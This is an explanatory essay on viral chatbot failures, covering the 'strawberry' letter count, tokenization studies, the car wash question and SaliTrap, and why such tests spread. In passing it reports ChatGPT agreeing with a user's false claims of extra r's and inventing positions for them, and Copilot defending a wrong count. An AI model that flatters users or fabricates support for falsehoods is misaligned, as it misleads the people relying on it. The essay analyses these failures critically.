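In the summer of 2024, the question of how many r's are in "strawberry" spread online. There are three, but ChatGPT and other leading chatbots often said there were two. Upworthy's *Man hilariously debates with ChatGPT* describes a TikTok video in which a man argues with ChatGPT about it. By late August, the technology press was explaining the mistake, as Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* records. News reports at the time said that OpenAI was working on a model code-named Strawberry, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, joined in by showing off the berries in his garden.

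The chatbots often defended the answer with reasoning that was stranger than the answer itself. The blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024) reproduces an exchange in which ChatGPT counted one r in "straw" and two in "berry", added them to get three, and then said that the combined word still had only two.

### What people took "two" to prove

Users of the Straight Dope message board argued about the mistake in a long thread, *Ask ChatGPT how many r's are in the word strawberry*. The user who started the thread had asked ChatGPT for a poem whose lines began with the letters of "strawberry". ChatGPT agreed that three lines began with r, but concluded that the poem must be wrong. Microsoft's Copilot listed the letters for another user and agreed that the third, eighth and ninth were r's. It then said that the third was the same as the other two, which left only two "unique"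 r's.

One user in the thread thought this settled the matter, because nobody who understood the concept of R, or of spelling, would make such a mistake. The user argued that if models learned concepts and not just words, it would be harder to find simple questions that they get very wrong. Someone else replied with a list of exams that GPT-4 had done well on, including the bar exam, and said that we should expect a mind unlike ours to have different weaknesses.

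A third user imagined a very intelligent person who knows no English and learns to communicate using only numbered codes. From long experience, the person works out that codes 37 and 58 together mean a small red fruit, and can tell you its color. But if you asked how many times code 14, which stands for the letter r, appears in 37 and 58, the person would probably get the answer wrong. They understand what a strawberry is but have never seen the word's letters.

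Another suggestion was that "two" correctly answers a slightly different question. When a child asks how many r's are in "strawberry", they may only want to know whether to write "-bery" or "-berry". If the models had learned from conversations like that, "two" would be a natural reply. This might explain the first answer, but it can't explain why Copilot still answered "two" after listing every letter.

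### From letters to numbers

The thought experiment is close to what happens in a language model. A separate program called a tokenizer converts text into tokens before it reaches the model. Most current models use a method called byte-pair encoding. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains that this method chooses tokens according to how often they appear in text. It starts from single characters and finds the pair that most often occurs side by side. If that pair is "t" and "h", "th" becomes a token. The method then counts again, treating "th" as one unit, and might add "the" next. It continues until the list of tokens reaches a chosen size, typically 50,000 to 200,000.

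Tokens save a lot of computing because a model makes a separate prediction for every token it writes. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "The capital of Spain is Madrid", which has 25 letters but only six tokens.

The tokenizer of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in the summer of 2024, splits "strawberry" into the tokens "st", "raw" and "berry". The model receives only each token's number in the tokenizer's list. It looks up an embedding for each number, a long series of values that training has adjusted to reflect how the token is used. The embedding for "berry" has to help predict nearby words, which doesn't require recording that "berry" contains two r's.

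The same word can also become different tokens. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists 16 ways of writing "strawberry", with different capitals, spaces and punctuation, and reports that GPT-4's tokenizer uses 22 different tokens for them. A model has to learn how each of these tokens is spelled.

To count the r's, a model can recall how many there are in each token (none in "st", one in "raw", two in "berry") and add them up. Or it can recall each token's spelling, write out the letters one by one, and count the r's. Either way, it must have learned the spelling from its training text, where people rarely mention that "berry" has two r's.

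Models can usually spell a word, which would be impossible if they got no information about spelling from the number they receive in its place. Popular explanations sometimes go too far on this point. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024), for example, says that models can't reason over the word because they only receive a number. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) looked for information about letters inside 16 openly available models with up to 14 billion parameters. They used probes, simple programs trained to read a particular fact from a model's internal values. In all 16 models, probes identified a word's first and last letters more accurately than guesses based on clues such as its length. About 70 percent of this information was already in the embeddings, before any further processing by the model.

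Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that models often compute the right count but fail to output it. They asked models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how many times a letter appeared in a word, where the correct answer was one, two or three. The models did little better than the 33 percent expected from guessing, and some nearly always answered "1". Yet in most layers, probes could recover the correct count more than 80 percent of the time. The last layers seemed to replace that count with a default answer.

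This explanation is appealing but uncertain, because a probe can predict the number of r's by detecting something else. Longer words tend to contain more r's, so a probe that detects only a word's length will do better than chance. Acharya and colleagues found that they could measure counting properly only after choosing words that removed such shortcuts. Datta and colleagues tested their probes on new words, which rules out memorization but not shortcuts like length.

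### Which words go wrong

GPT-4o was usually right about other words. Conde and colleagues asked it to count the r's in 7,790 English words, and it got 1,188 wrong, or 15.25 percent. Many English words have only one r or none, which presumably helped. Someone who tested a random word would probably have seen a correct answer and thought no more about it. "Strawberry" became famous because it is one of the words that models got wrong.

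In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) studied which words are difficult. They had eight models count every letter in 10,000 words, and marked a word as wrong if any of its counts was wrong. The best model failed on 17 percent of the words, and most failed on more than half. Common words were no easier than rare ones. Errors were only weakly related to the number of tokens in a word, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.30 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). They were more strongly related to the number of repeated letters, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.72.

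The models seldom reported a letter that wasn't in the word, so they seemed able to identify which letters were there but not how many. When a letter appeared two or three times, their counts were usually too low, as in the answer "two" for "strawberry". If a letter appeared exactly twice, it made little difference whether both were in the same token or in different ones. Fu and colleagues conclude that counting is the main difficulty and that tokens don't play a fundamental role. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, used a much larger set of questions and also found that a word's length and the true count predicted errors better than its tokens did. Tokens mattered more when a model had to locate a letter in a word, and longer tokens made this harder.

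These results show that tokens don't explain well why one word is harder than another. But the tokenizer hides the letters of nearly every word, so it could make them all harder by a similar amount. To test this, researchers have to change what the model receives.

Rabe and colleagues did this by training two versions of a small model on the same text in the same order, one with ordinary embeddings and one with embeddings that included each token's spelling. The ordinary version gave two as the number of r's in "strawberry", and the other gave three. On a larger set of counting questions, including the spelling raised accuracy from 12.6 to 27.4 percent. So the missing letters were part of the problem, but the model still got most of the questions wrong. It had fewer than a billion parameters, and a larger one might have made better use of the spelling.

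### Separating the letters

A user can also separate the letters with spaces or punctuation, so that each becomes a separate token. Zhang, Cao and You (2024) tried this with GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*. They generated random strings of a's and b's and asked the model to count the a's. In some trials the model had to answer at once, and in others it wrote down a running total. The table shows how often it was right.

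| Length and method | Ordinary tokens | Each letter a separate token |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 letters, answering at once | 30.1% | 50.7% |
| 10–20 letters, counting step by step | 45.7% | 96.8% |
| 30–40 letters, answering at once | 6.4% | 7.9% |
| 30–40 letters, counting step by step | 2.0% | 56.1% |

The model did well only when it had separate letters and counted step by step. With ordinary tokens, counting step by step helped on short strings, though much less than with separate letters, and made results slightly worse on long strings. Keeping a running total is little use if the model doesn't know how much to add for each token. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less affected by the use of ordinary tokens. Counting step by step, it got 86.3 percent of the shorter strings right with ordinary tokens and 93 percent with separate letters.

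Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, instead rejected the token explanation. They made several open models process each letter of real words as a separate token, and the models did no better than before, with some doing worse. This may conflict less with Zhang and colleagues' results than it seems, because Xu and Ma didn't require the models to count step by step. Zhang and colleagues found that without step-by-step counting, separating the letters barely helped with long strings. It did help with short ones, though, so the two studies don't fully agree. Ordinary users also had mixed results. Some found that adding spaces between the letters fixed the answer, but Copilot still said two when asked about "s t r a w b e r r y".

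Both studies found that models count better when they write out their reasoning first. GPT-4o got 82.4 percent of Xu and Ma's letter-counting questions right when it answered in its usual way, and close to 100 percent when it reasoned first. There are two reasons to expect this. When a model spells a word out, it adds the separate letters to its own input, so it no longer has to recall them all at once. It also does more processing in total, because it does a fixed amount before each token it writes. If it writes "one" after the first r and "two" after the second, it can read the total so far and add to it.

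*A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* found that GPT-4o could answer correctly if the user first asked it to list the letters and then to count the r's in the list. Reasoning models do this without being asked. The primer found that o1-preview, which OpenAI had code-named Strawberry and released in September 2024, answered correctly after about 22 seconds.

Even then, a remembered answer can interfere with the count. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) quotes the reasoning of a model that found r's at positions 3, 8 and 9 and counted three. It then wrote, "But I must be wrong because I remember strawberry having two Rs". It rechecked the spelling, considered how the word sounds and wrote as if it were looking the word up in a dictionary before it answered three.

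### After everyone knew the answer

The user who started the Straight Dope thread expected ChatGPT to give the right answer once enough web pages contained it. Another user in the thread asked Copilot to count the r's in an invented word, "strawgorfler", and it correctly answered three. For "strawgorrfler", it correctly answered four when asked straight afterwards, but answered three in a new chat. The invented words made a better test because no web page could have contained the answer.

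By 2025, a correct "three" for "strawberry" was weak evidence that a model could count letters. The question and its answer appeared widely on the web, and so probably in the training data, and companies had an obvious reason to train their models on it. Such training can work without teaching a model to count in general. Conde and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on examples of counting r's, which cut its error rate on r's from 15.25 to 0.74 percent. Its error rate on the letter m also fell, from 11.77 to 1.60 percent, but its error rate on the letter a hardly changed. When Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 to count a given letter, its accuracy doubled to 70.4 percent, but its accuracy on a closely related task, counting the different letters in a word, fell from 57.8 to 35 percent.

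On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) described as putting "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands". Within hours, people were asking it how many b's are in "blueberry", and it answered three instead of two. The Journal, an Irish news site, reported the mistake and the mockery that followed, including a post by Kieran Healy, who had tried at length to correct GPT-5. Other users got the right answer. In repeated trials that month, the chat version of GPT-5 was always right about "strawberry" but often wrong about "blueberry", while most other leading models were right about both.

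GPT-5 may have made this mistake partly because the system decided for each question whether to answer quickly or think for longer. A question about the spelling of "blueberry" looks easy, so the system could well have chosen a quick answer. The mistake is odd because models usually count too few repeated letters, not too many. The model may have learned the answer to the strawberry question, "three", too well and applied it to another berry, much as GPT-4 applied the farmer's solution to an elevator. That is only a guess, but it fits the fact that the same model never got "strawberry" wrong.

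The software developer Charlie Meyer confirmed the mistake for himself. In *The GPT-5 Launch Was Concerning*, he wrote that it would be stupid to conclude from "blueberry" that human-level AI is never coming, but that the mistake does raise doubts. He had expected GPT-5 to be a much bigger step than it was, so he took even a small failure somewhat seriously.

AI systems were still getting this kind of question wrong in September 2026. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a viral video in which ChatGPT's voice mode says that "seventeen" has three e's, when it has four. The voice mode spelled the word correctly several times and still said three. It also said that it was running on GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee replied that it used an older model, which could pass difficult questions to a stronger one and hadn't done so here. Anyone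 who took the video as a test of GPT-6 was therefore judging a different model.

There is less evidence about how the newest models do on words they haven't seen. Rabe and colleagues reported in January 2026 that many models had improved on the usual strawberry prompt but that recent ones still made mistakes on small variations of it. The large experiments on letter counting mostly used models from 2024 or small open ones. GPT-4o was already almost perfect in 2024 when it reasoned first, so a leading model of late 2026 should rarely miscount the letters in an unfamiliar word if it does the same. It can also write a short program to count the letters, which the coding models in Xu and Ma's study did perfectly.

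### Is it a fair test?

Miessler (2025), in *The Worst AI Metric*, argues that counting letters is a poor measure of AI. A writer interrupted in the middle of a sentence and asked how many vowels it has won't know either, and nobody hires writers to count vowels. This is a good reason not to judge a model's writing by its counting. But the chatbots weren't doing another task when people asked them about "strawberry", and a writer who had finished the sentence could go back and count.

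People make mistakes like this too, even when they study the problem. Conde and colleagues print the tokens of "strawberry" as "str", "raw" and "berry", which together have four r's. Fu and colleagues print a prompt that uses "strawberry" to show models how to count letters, but it leaves out the t. Nobody would conclude that these researchers don't understand letters. They would presumably correct the mistakes as soon as someone pointed them out, while Copilot and ChatGPT often didn't.

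The first wrong answer is therefore weak evidence about anything except letter counting. A system could know a lot about strawberries and still fail because of the way it receives text, as in the thought experiment about numbered codes. In *How Many r's are there in strawberry*, a discussion on a forum for users of a writing program, one user replied to the explanation about tokens that the tool must be "fundamentally flawed". That was fair in 2024 for someone who wanted to count letters, but it doesn't follow that the same tool would be bad at finding grammar errors, which depends much less on seeing individual letters.

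In two conversations, the chatbot's later answers depended more on what had already been said than on the letters it had just written. Once Copilot had listed the letters one by one, they were in its input, so tokenization no longer explained the mistake well. It still defended its first answer. ChatGPT made the opposite mistake in another Straight Dope user's conversation by giving up a correct answer. It had found three r's in "strawberry" spelled backwards, but when the user claimed to see four, then five, it agreed each time and made up positions for the extra letters.

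The person in the thought experiment might also guess wrong, but would probably know that it was a guess. The chatbots of 2024 usually gave no warning that their answers might be wrong. This matters beyond spelling because people rely on a system's confidence to decide which answers to check. But one conversation about the spelling of "strawberry" can't show how often a model is confident and wrong about more important things. Measuring that takes many questions on different subjects, including some that the model has no way of answering.

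## Whether to walk or drive to the car wash

In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 meters away, and asked, "Should I walk or drive?" ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the post soon drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Some later tests put the car wash 100 meters away and got much the same answers.

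The question looks like an ordinary one about a short trip, and the usual answer to such questions is to walk. Unlike the altered riddles, it doesn't resemble a famous puzzle.

Jo sorted the wrong answers of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. About 70 percent treated the question as one about distance and said that 100 meters is a one- or two-minute walk. Another 20 percent or so added that walking saves fuel and is better for the environment. The remaining 10 percent mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. One of these answers included the line "You can drive your car through the wash bay when you arrive."

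IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes two main reactions. Skeptics took the answers as confirmation that AI isn't very intelligent, and one wrote, "Forget the Turing test if an LLM can't pass the car wash test". Others blamed the people asking, and one called the question a "stupid and unclear example".

### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

Opper, a company that gives customers access to many firms' models through one service, asked 53 models the 50-meter question. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that, on a single run, 11 models chose "drive" and 42 chose "walk".

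Opper then asked each model ten more times. Only five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's models (Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 were right between one and eight times, and 33 were never right. GPT-5 was right seven times, while the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right.

Some of the single-run passes were flukes. Perplexity's Sonar had answered "drive" on the grounds that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes more pollution than driving 50 meters. In the ten later runs, it gave the same argument but answered "walk" every time. Kimi K2.5 had also passed at first, then split its ten answers evenly. General ability doesn't explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small, older model, got a perfect score while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only four times.

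Opper also asked for a human baseline. The company Rapidata asked 10,000 people the same question with the same two options, and 71.5 percent chose "drive". Wunderlich had expected far more. The article claims that people did better than 48 of the 53 models, but seven models scored at least 80 percent, so the correct number is 46.

It also says that GPT-5, with seven right answers out of ten, was about as reliable as the average person. But the human figure of 71.5 percent is the share of people who got the question right when asked once, while GPT-5's 70 percent is the share of right answers from one model asked ten times. Someone who knows the answer would presumably give it every time, so the human figure doesn't mean that a typical person would get it wrong three times in ten.

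Even so, the human result makes a single wrong answer weaker evidence that a model lacks understanding. Nearly everyone who chose "walk" must know that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed there. Suppose that a model with this knowledge slips as often as people do, 28.5 percent of the time, and that a model without it always says "walk". One "walk" then has a diagnostic value of 0.285. It would lower a reader's belief that the model has the knowledge from 50 percent to about 22 percent, which is far from proof that it doesn't. Ten wrong answers out of ten are harder to explain as slips.

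### Is the question ambiguous?

The question doesn't say where the car is. People tend to assume that a question is sincere, and hardly anyone would sincerely ask how to take a car to a car wash. A cooperative listener may therefore look for a situation in which walking is a real option, such as the car already being at the car wash. Claude Opus 4.5's advice to "walk to the car wash, then drive your car through the wash" would be fine in that situation, though it sounds absurd if the car is at home.

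This could explain some of the human answers too, but so could inattention. Rapidata runs short surveys inside mobile apps, where people can answer a question instead of watching an advertisement. They gain nothing by answering correctly, and nobody asked them to explain their choice.

Most of the models gave reasons, usually the short distance and fuel, and rarely mentioned the car being somewhere else. Jo also ran a version that gave the model facts about the user, including that she was at home and her Honda Civic was in the driveway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still recommended walking in 14 of 20 trials. It had never been right without those facts, so missing information explained some of its errors, but not most of them.

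A model could avoid the ambiguity by asking where the car is, but Chris Hay of IBM thought that models that did this all the time "would get annoying really quickly". It is easier to answer "drive, unless the car is already there".

### Making the model state the goal

Jo became interested in the question because an interview-coaching program called InterviewMate had answered "drive" when the ordinary chatbots answered "walk". The program gave its language model several kinds of instructions, and Jo wanted to know which of them had helped.

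One was STAR, a method job applicants use to organize their answers. The model had to describe the situation, task, action and result, in that order. Jo tested it on the 100-meter question with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) then tested it with the newer Sonnet 4.6.

| Model | Instructions | Answered "drive" |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | none | 0 of 20 |
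| Sonnet 4.5 | act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | adviser, with facts about the user | 6 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | adviser, with STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | adviser, with STAR and facts about the user | 19 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | adviser, with STAR | 20 of 20, then 100 of 100 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | STAR inside a long prompt, first user profile | 0 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | STAR inside a long prompt, second user profile | 6 of 20 |

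The task step seems to have made the difference. With STAR alone, Sonnet 4.5 wrote a task mainly about the car, such as getting it to the car wash, in all 17 of its correct answers, and one about the person in the three wrong answers. Once the model had written that the car needed to get there, "drive" was the natural continuation.

STAR gave Sonnet 4.5 no new facts, so the model apparently had the relevant knowledge and wasn't using it, which makes the failure one of performance more than competence. Its response to a follow-up question also suggests this. When it had no instructions and answered "walk", it nearly always corrected itself after Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", though that question gives away most of the answer.

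The long prompt in the last two rows came from InterviewMate. By March the program had begun to answer "walk", and Jo found that its instructions had grown to more than 60 lines. They still included STAR, but also told the model to "lead with specifics". In one trial, Sonnet 4.6 began with "Short answer: Walk." Only then did it go through the four steps and correctly identify that the car had to be at the car wash.

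Jo concludes that the long prompt failed because it made the model answer before reasoning. The example is persuasive, but the long prompt differed from the short one in many other ways, including telling the model to play a job candidate. Jo didn't test the long prompt without its instruction to lead with specifics. Jo also didn't ask Sonnet 4.6 the question without any instructions, so it isn't clear how much STAR contributed to the model's perfect score.

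Neither study included a similar question to which the right answer was "walk", so an instruction that only made the model more likely to recommend driving would have scored as well as one that made it take into account that the car had to be at the car wash.

### Going to the car wash for a gift card

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in *The Model Says Walk* by changing the errand to buying a gift card at the car wash, which doesn't require the car. A model that understands why people drive to a car wash should recommend driving for the wash and walking for the gift card, while one that has only learned to prefer driving will recommend it for both.

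Researchers began with seven open models, whose internal probabilities they could read directly. They compared how strongly each model favored "walk" over "drive" for trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop, at distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. If a model's choice depended on the car having to be there, it would favor driving to the car wash equally strongly at every distance.

None of the seven models behaved quite like that. Their preference for walking declined with distance in much the same way for both errands, but it was weaker for the car wash. The purpose of the trip therefore affected their answers, but six of the models still favored walking to a car wash 100 meters away and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

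The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favored driving to the car wash at all distances, but more strongly at longer ones. It only slightly favored walking to a coffee shop 10 meters away, so a small influence was enough to make it favor driving. Its success on the car wash question is therefore weak evidence that it had worked out what the car wash required. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's perfect score might result from a similar leaning, but nobody seems to have asked it about gift cards.

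The models had to choose without writing anything first, so these measurements reflect snap judgments. When Opper asked GPT-OSS-120B to choose and give a reason, the model was right in only one of ten runs.

To test models for which only the answers are available, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions that differed by a few words at most. In one pair, the user has to move a couch in one question and a lamp in the other, and only the lamp is easy to carry. Some of the hidden requirements concerned whether a shop was open or offered a service, and 16 pairs required an object to be at the destination, as a car must be at a car wash. Ten models answered each question seven times in July 2026, and the table shows five of the models.

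| | Met a real requirement, all kinds | Met it when an object had to be there | Acted as if there were a requirement when there was none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 100% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 96% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 47% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 28% | 39% |
| People | 96% | not reported | 10% |

All ten models made the mistake in the last column more often than they overlooked a real requirement. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, looks perfect on questions like the car wash one, but it was too cautious in nearly a fifth of the cases where the simple option was fine, so someone who asked it only the viral question would have slightly overrated it.

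The human figures are biased upward because Li and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least four of five raters agreed. Their own car wash scenario was apparently excluded, since it is listed among those that failed this validation even after a rewrite. The list doesn't show whether the raters disagreed about washing the car, the gift card or something else, but the exclusion slightly supports the people who found the question unclear.

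Li and colleagues also tried instructions like Jo's. Telling a model to break the goal into steps before answering clearly helped only one of four models, DeepSeek R1, by about four percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 was already overlooking nothing, so it couldn't improve in that respect. GPT-5.4 could have improved a lot on the questions where an object had to be present, but the instruction raised its overall score on real requirements by less than half a point. Jo's result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 may still be right, but stating the goal doesn't fix the problem in every model.

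### Impossible errands

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) call this kind of failure salience bias. A prominent detail such as "50 meters" leads the model into a calculation, and the model overlooks something the task requires. In July 2026 they released SaliTrap, a collection of 1,145 questions designed to provoke the mistake.

The questions differ from the car wash question in one important way. That question offers a right answer, whereas SaliTrap's tasks are impossible, and a model succeeds only if it points this out and declines to make a plan. They are of four kinds:

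- The tool lacks something it needs, as when someone wants to carry water in a slotted spoon.
- The setting makes the action impossible, such as using a lighter 50 meters underwater.
- The task reverses cause and effect or requires an ability that bodies don't have. One example is buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain.
- Something merely looks like what the rules require, such as a photograph of banknotes offered as payment.

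The questions also contain an average of about six numbers, such as prices, times and distances, which make them look like ordinary planning problems. The models did worse on questions with more numbers.

Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8 percent of the questions. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5 percent, eight models scored below 30 percent, and MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 8.8 percent. All 12 models failed on the same 207 questions.

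These scores don't estimate how often the models make such mistakes in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected questions that caused failures. They say they built the collection to expose weaknesses. Four strong models took turns answering the draft questions. If a model made the intended mistake and the wording sounded natural, the draft could go into the collection. If the model avoided the mistake, another model rewrote the question to hide the trap better. These four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were also among the 12 whose scores the researchers reported. A model could score 54.8 percent on these questions and still very rarely make mistakes on ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues also collected no human answers, so it is unknown how many people would start adding up the prices.

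### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

A model that plans how to carry water in a slotted spoon may lack the knowledge that the spoon has holes, or may have it and not use it. To find out which, Wu and colleagues took answers from four models (Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1) in which the model had identified the problem but produced the plan anyway, and asked the questions again in three ways. In one version they hinted that the task might not be feasible, and in another they revealed the trap. In the third they dropped the story and its numbers and asked only about the underlying fact, such as whether a slotted spoon can hold water.

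When Wu and colleagues revealed the trap or asked about the fact alone, all four models answered correctly in more than 90 percent of the cases they had previously got wrong. The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge but that the task's framing suppresses it.

The test supports that conclusion only for the answers the researchers went back to. In those, the model had already mentioned the problem, so it knew about it, as expected. The researchers didn't ask again about the more puzzling failures, in which a model completed the whole plan without objecting. Missing knowledge seems unlikely to explain those failures either, since models have read a great deal about spoons, but this experiment doesn't rule it out. Telling a model about the trap is also a poor way to test whether it already knew, because doing so gives it the answer.

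Wu and colleagues also overstate how often models go along with tasks they know to be impossible. They report that GLM-5.1 did so 86.2 percent of the time after recognizing the trap, but that figure leaves out every case in which it recognized the trap at once and declined. Including those cases lowers the figure to about 56 percent, which is still high.

Here too, a sentence or so telling the model to check first whether the task was feasible made both models it was tried on more likely to avoid the traps. But every task in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. This matters because, in Li and colleagues' pairs, an instruction to imagine that something important was missing made DeepSeek R1 infer requirements that weren't there in a further 31 percent of cases. To know whether the feasibility check improved the models' judgment, one would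 also have to test them on feasible tasks, such as lifting vegetables out of a pan with a slotted spoon.

### Newer models and new wordings

In IBM's article, the researcher Marina Danilevsky said that the car wash question would no longer work for anyone who tried it at home, because it had been on Reddit and "it's been learned". This was true of only some models. In a later Opper poll, *I want to wash my car*, 36 of the 49 models that voted still chose walking. Many were older models, which couldn't have learned the answer from a discussion that began after their training. GLM-5 also chose walking, though it had been right in eight of ten runs in February.

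The leading companies' newer models did better. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all chose "drive" when Opper asked them the original question. By the end of July, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.5 had also chosen "drive" for a slightly reworded version, in Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*. Each model answered only once, and the February test had shown that one right answer can be a fluke.

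The result can also depend on which settings a person uses. Horrocks's *The Carwash Test, Part II* covers 89 answers collected from consumer chat apps between March and May 2026. In its version of the question, the user says only that the car is dirty and the car wash is 100 feet away, then asks whether to walk or drive. Thirty-four of the answers were wrong. With their "thinking" setting off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word. With it on, GPT-5.4 still failed, replying that driving 100 feet to a car wash because the car is dirty "is how a joke starts", but the other three passed.

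Hay had told IBM that the models that failed were mostly small ones or ones with thinking turned off, and the GPT results are largely consistent with this. But more thinking didn't always help. In April, DeepSeek R1 worked out the right answer, then treated the question as a riddle and changed its answer to "walk". It passed in May, after an update. Qwen3.6-Plus failed in all three of its modes.

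A system's answer to the car wash question is evidence of how it handles a misleading detail. Someone who wants to know whether the system can reason about a contract would learn more by checking a legal brief it has written. The *Methodology* page for these tests therefore goes too far when it argues that a system that can write a legal brief but fails on the car wash "hasn't demonstrated reasoning".

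Some models still answered new wordings of the question incorrectly in July. Li and colleagues asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on one's car, and on average the ten models correctly chose driving only 46 percent of the time. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time on all 16 questions in which an object had to be at the destination, so the better models weren't just repeating an answer about car washes. The published tests don't cover the leading models of December 2026, which are newer than any of these.

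Claude Fable 5 called the car wash question "a classic trick question" in its answer to Opper, which suggests that it had seen the question or one very like it. Its answer, "drive", is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than the same answer would have been in February. A better test would be to ask it whether to walk or drive to the car wash for a gift card.

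## How the tests arise, wear out and get replaced

Many informal tests begin with someone trying to show what the latest AI can't do. In 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, described a cycle in which a company demonstrates an impressive new system, and someone, usually Marcus, finds easy tasks that it fails and argues that they require real intelligence. A bigger model then manages the tasks, and the critics look for slightly harder ones. Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, agreed that things had often gone that way.

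The six tests described so far fit this pattern only in part.

| Test | Who set it | What people took a result to show | When machines met it | What people tried next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing for human | Alan Turing, 1950 | Pass: it does what we would call thinking | 2024 with one partner, 2025 with two | Pronoun puzzles, longer conversations |
| Pronoun puzzles | Hector Levesque, 2011 | Pass: it is very probably thinking | 2019 | WinoGrande, tests of reasons |
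| Explaining jokes | Geoffrey Hinton, who described it in 2023 | Pass: it understands quite a lot | 2022 for some jokes, not yet reliably in 2025 | Ruined puns, choosing the funniest card |
| Nonsense questions and altered riddles | Douglas Hofstadter and David Bender, 2022, then many others | Failure: it has no concepts, or only repeats stored solutions | Late 2022 for Hofstadter's questions, 2026 for most altered riddles (best model) | New alterations |
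| Counting letters | Chatbot users, 2024 | Failure: it has no grasp of letters or spelling | September 2024, by a reasoning model | "Blueberry", invented words, "seventeen" |
| The car wash | Kévin, on Mastodon, February 2026 | Failure: it can't really reason | A few models at once, more of the leading ones by July 2026 | Gift cards, new tires, impossible errands |

The first three tests became known for what a pass would show, and the other three for what a failure showed. This is probably because silly mistakes became more surprising than successes as machines became more capable.

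Machines also took less time to meet newer tests, from 74 years for Turing's to a few months for "strawberry". Faster progress explains some of this, but so does the way the tests were chosen. Turing set his test before there was a program to try it on, while the questions about "strawberry" and the car wash became famous because existing chatbots got them wrong. Such questions are often only just beyond current systems, so the next systems have a good chance of answering them correctly.

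### What makes a test spread

The strawberry and car wash questions had several advantages over a pronoun test with 273 sentences. People find them easy, so a wrong answer is startling. Anyone can check the answer, and the question and the mistake fit in one screenshot. An error in a long contract may do far more harm, but most people wouldn't recognize it in a screenshot.

All of this makes failures more visible than successes, because hardly anyone posts a screenshot of a chatbot spelling a word correctly. Bored Panda's *AI Is Not Doing So Well And Here Are 57 Hilarious Examples* (2026) draws on r/stupidAI, a forum where people share screenshots of AI's mistakes and conclude that it won't take over the world soon.

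A collection like this can't show how often a system fails. Suppose people ask a chatbot ten million questions in a day, and it makes a ridiculous mistake once in every 10,000. That makes 1,000 mistakes to choose from. If a new version makes a tenth as many, there are still 100, enough for another list of 57.

The screenshots also show only mistakes that someone noticed. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) separates failures that a user reacts to from those that a user misses, such as when an AI silently drops one of several requirements. The researchers call the second kind the most dangerous, because the user leaves believing that the task went well. Such failures can't go viral until somebody spots them, so the public mostly sees mistakes that were unlikely to fool anyone.

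Choosing questions because a system failed them can also make its successor look better than it is. In 2022 Alexander retried six questions that the original GPT-3 had got wrong, and a newer version got four right. Ernest Davis, who had devised the tests with Marcus, objected that this method couldn't detect questions that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. Suppose two equally good versions each answer any question correctly half the time, at random. The second will get about half of the questions that the first failed right, and will seem to have improved. Marcus reports that when Davis went through the full set of questions, the newer version gave fewer absurd answers, but the overall difference was modest and some answers had got worse.

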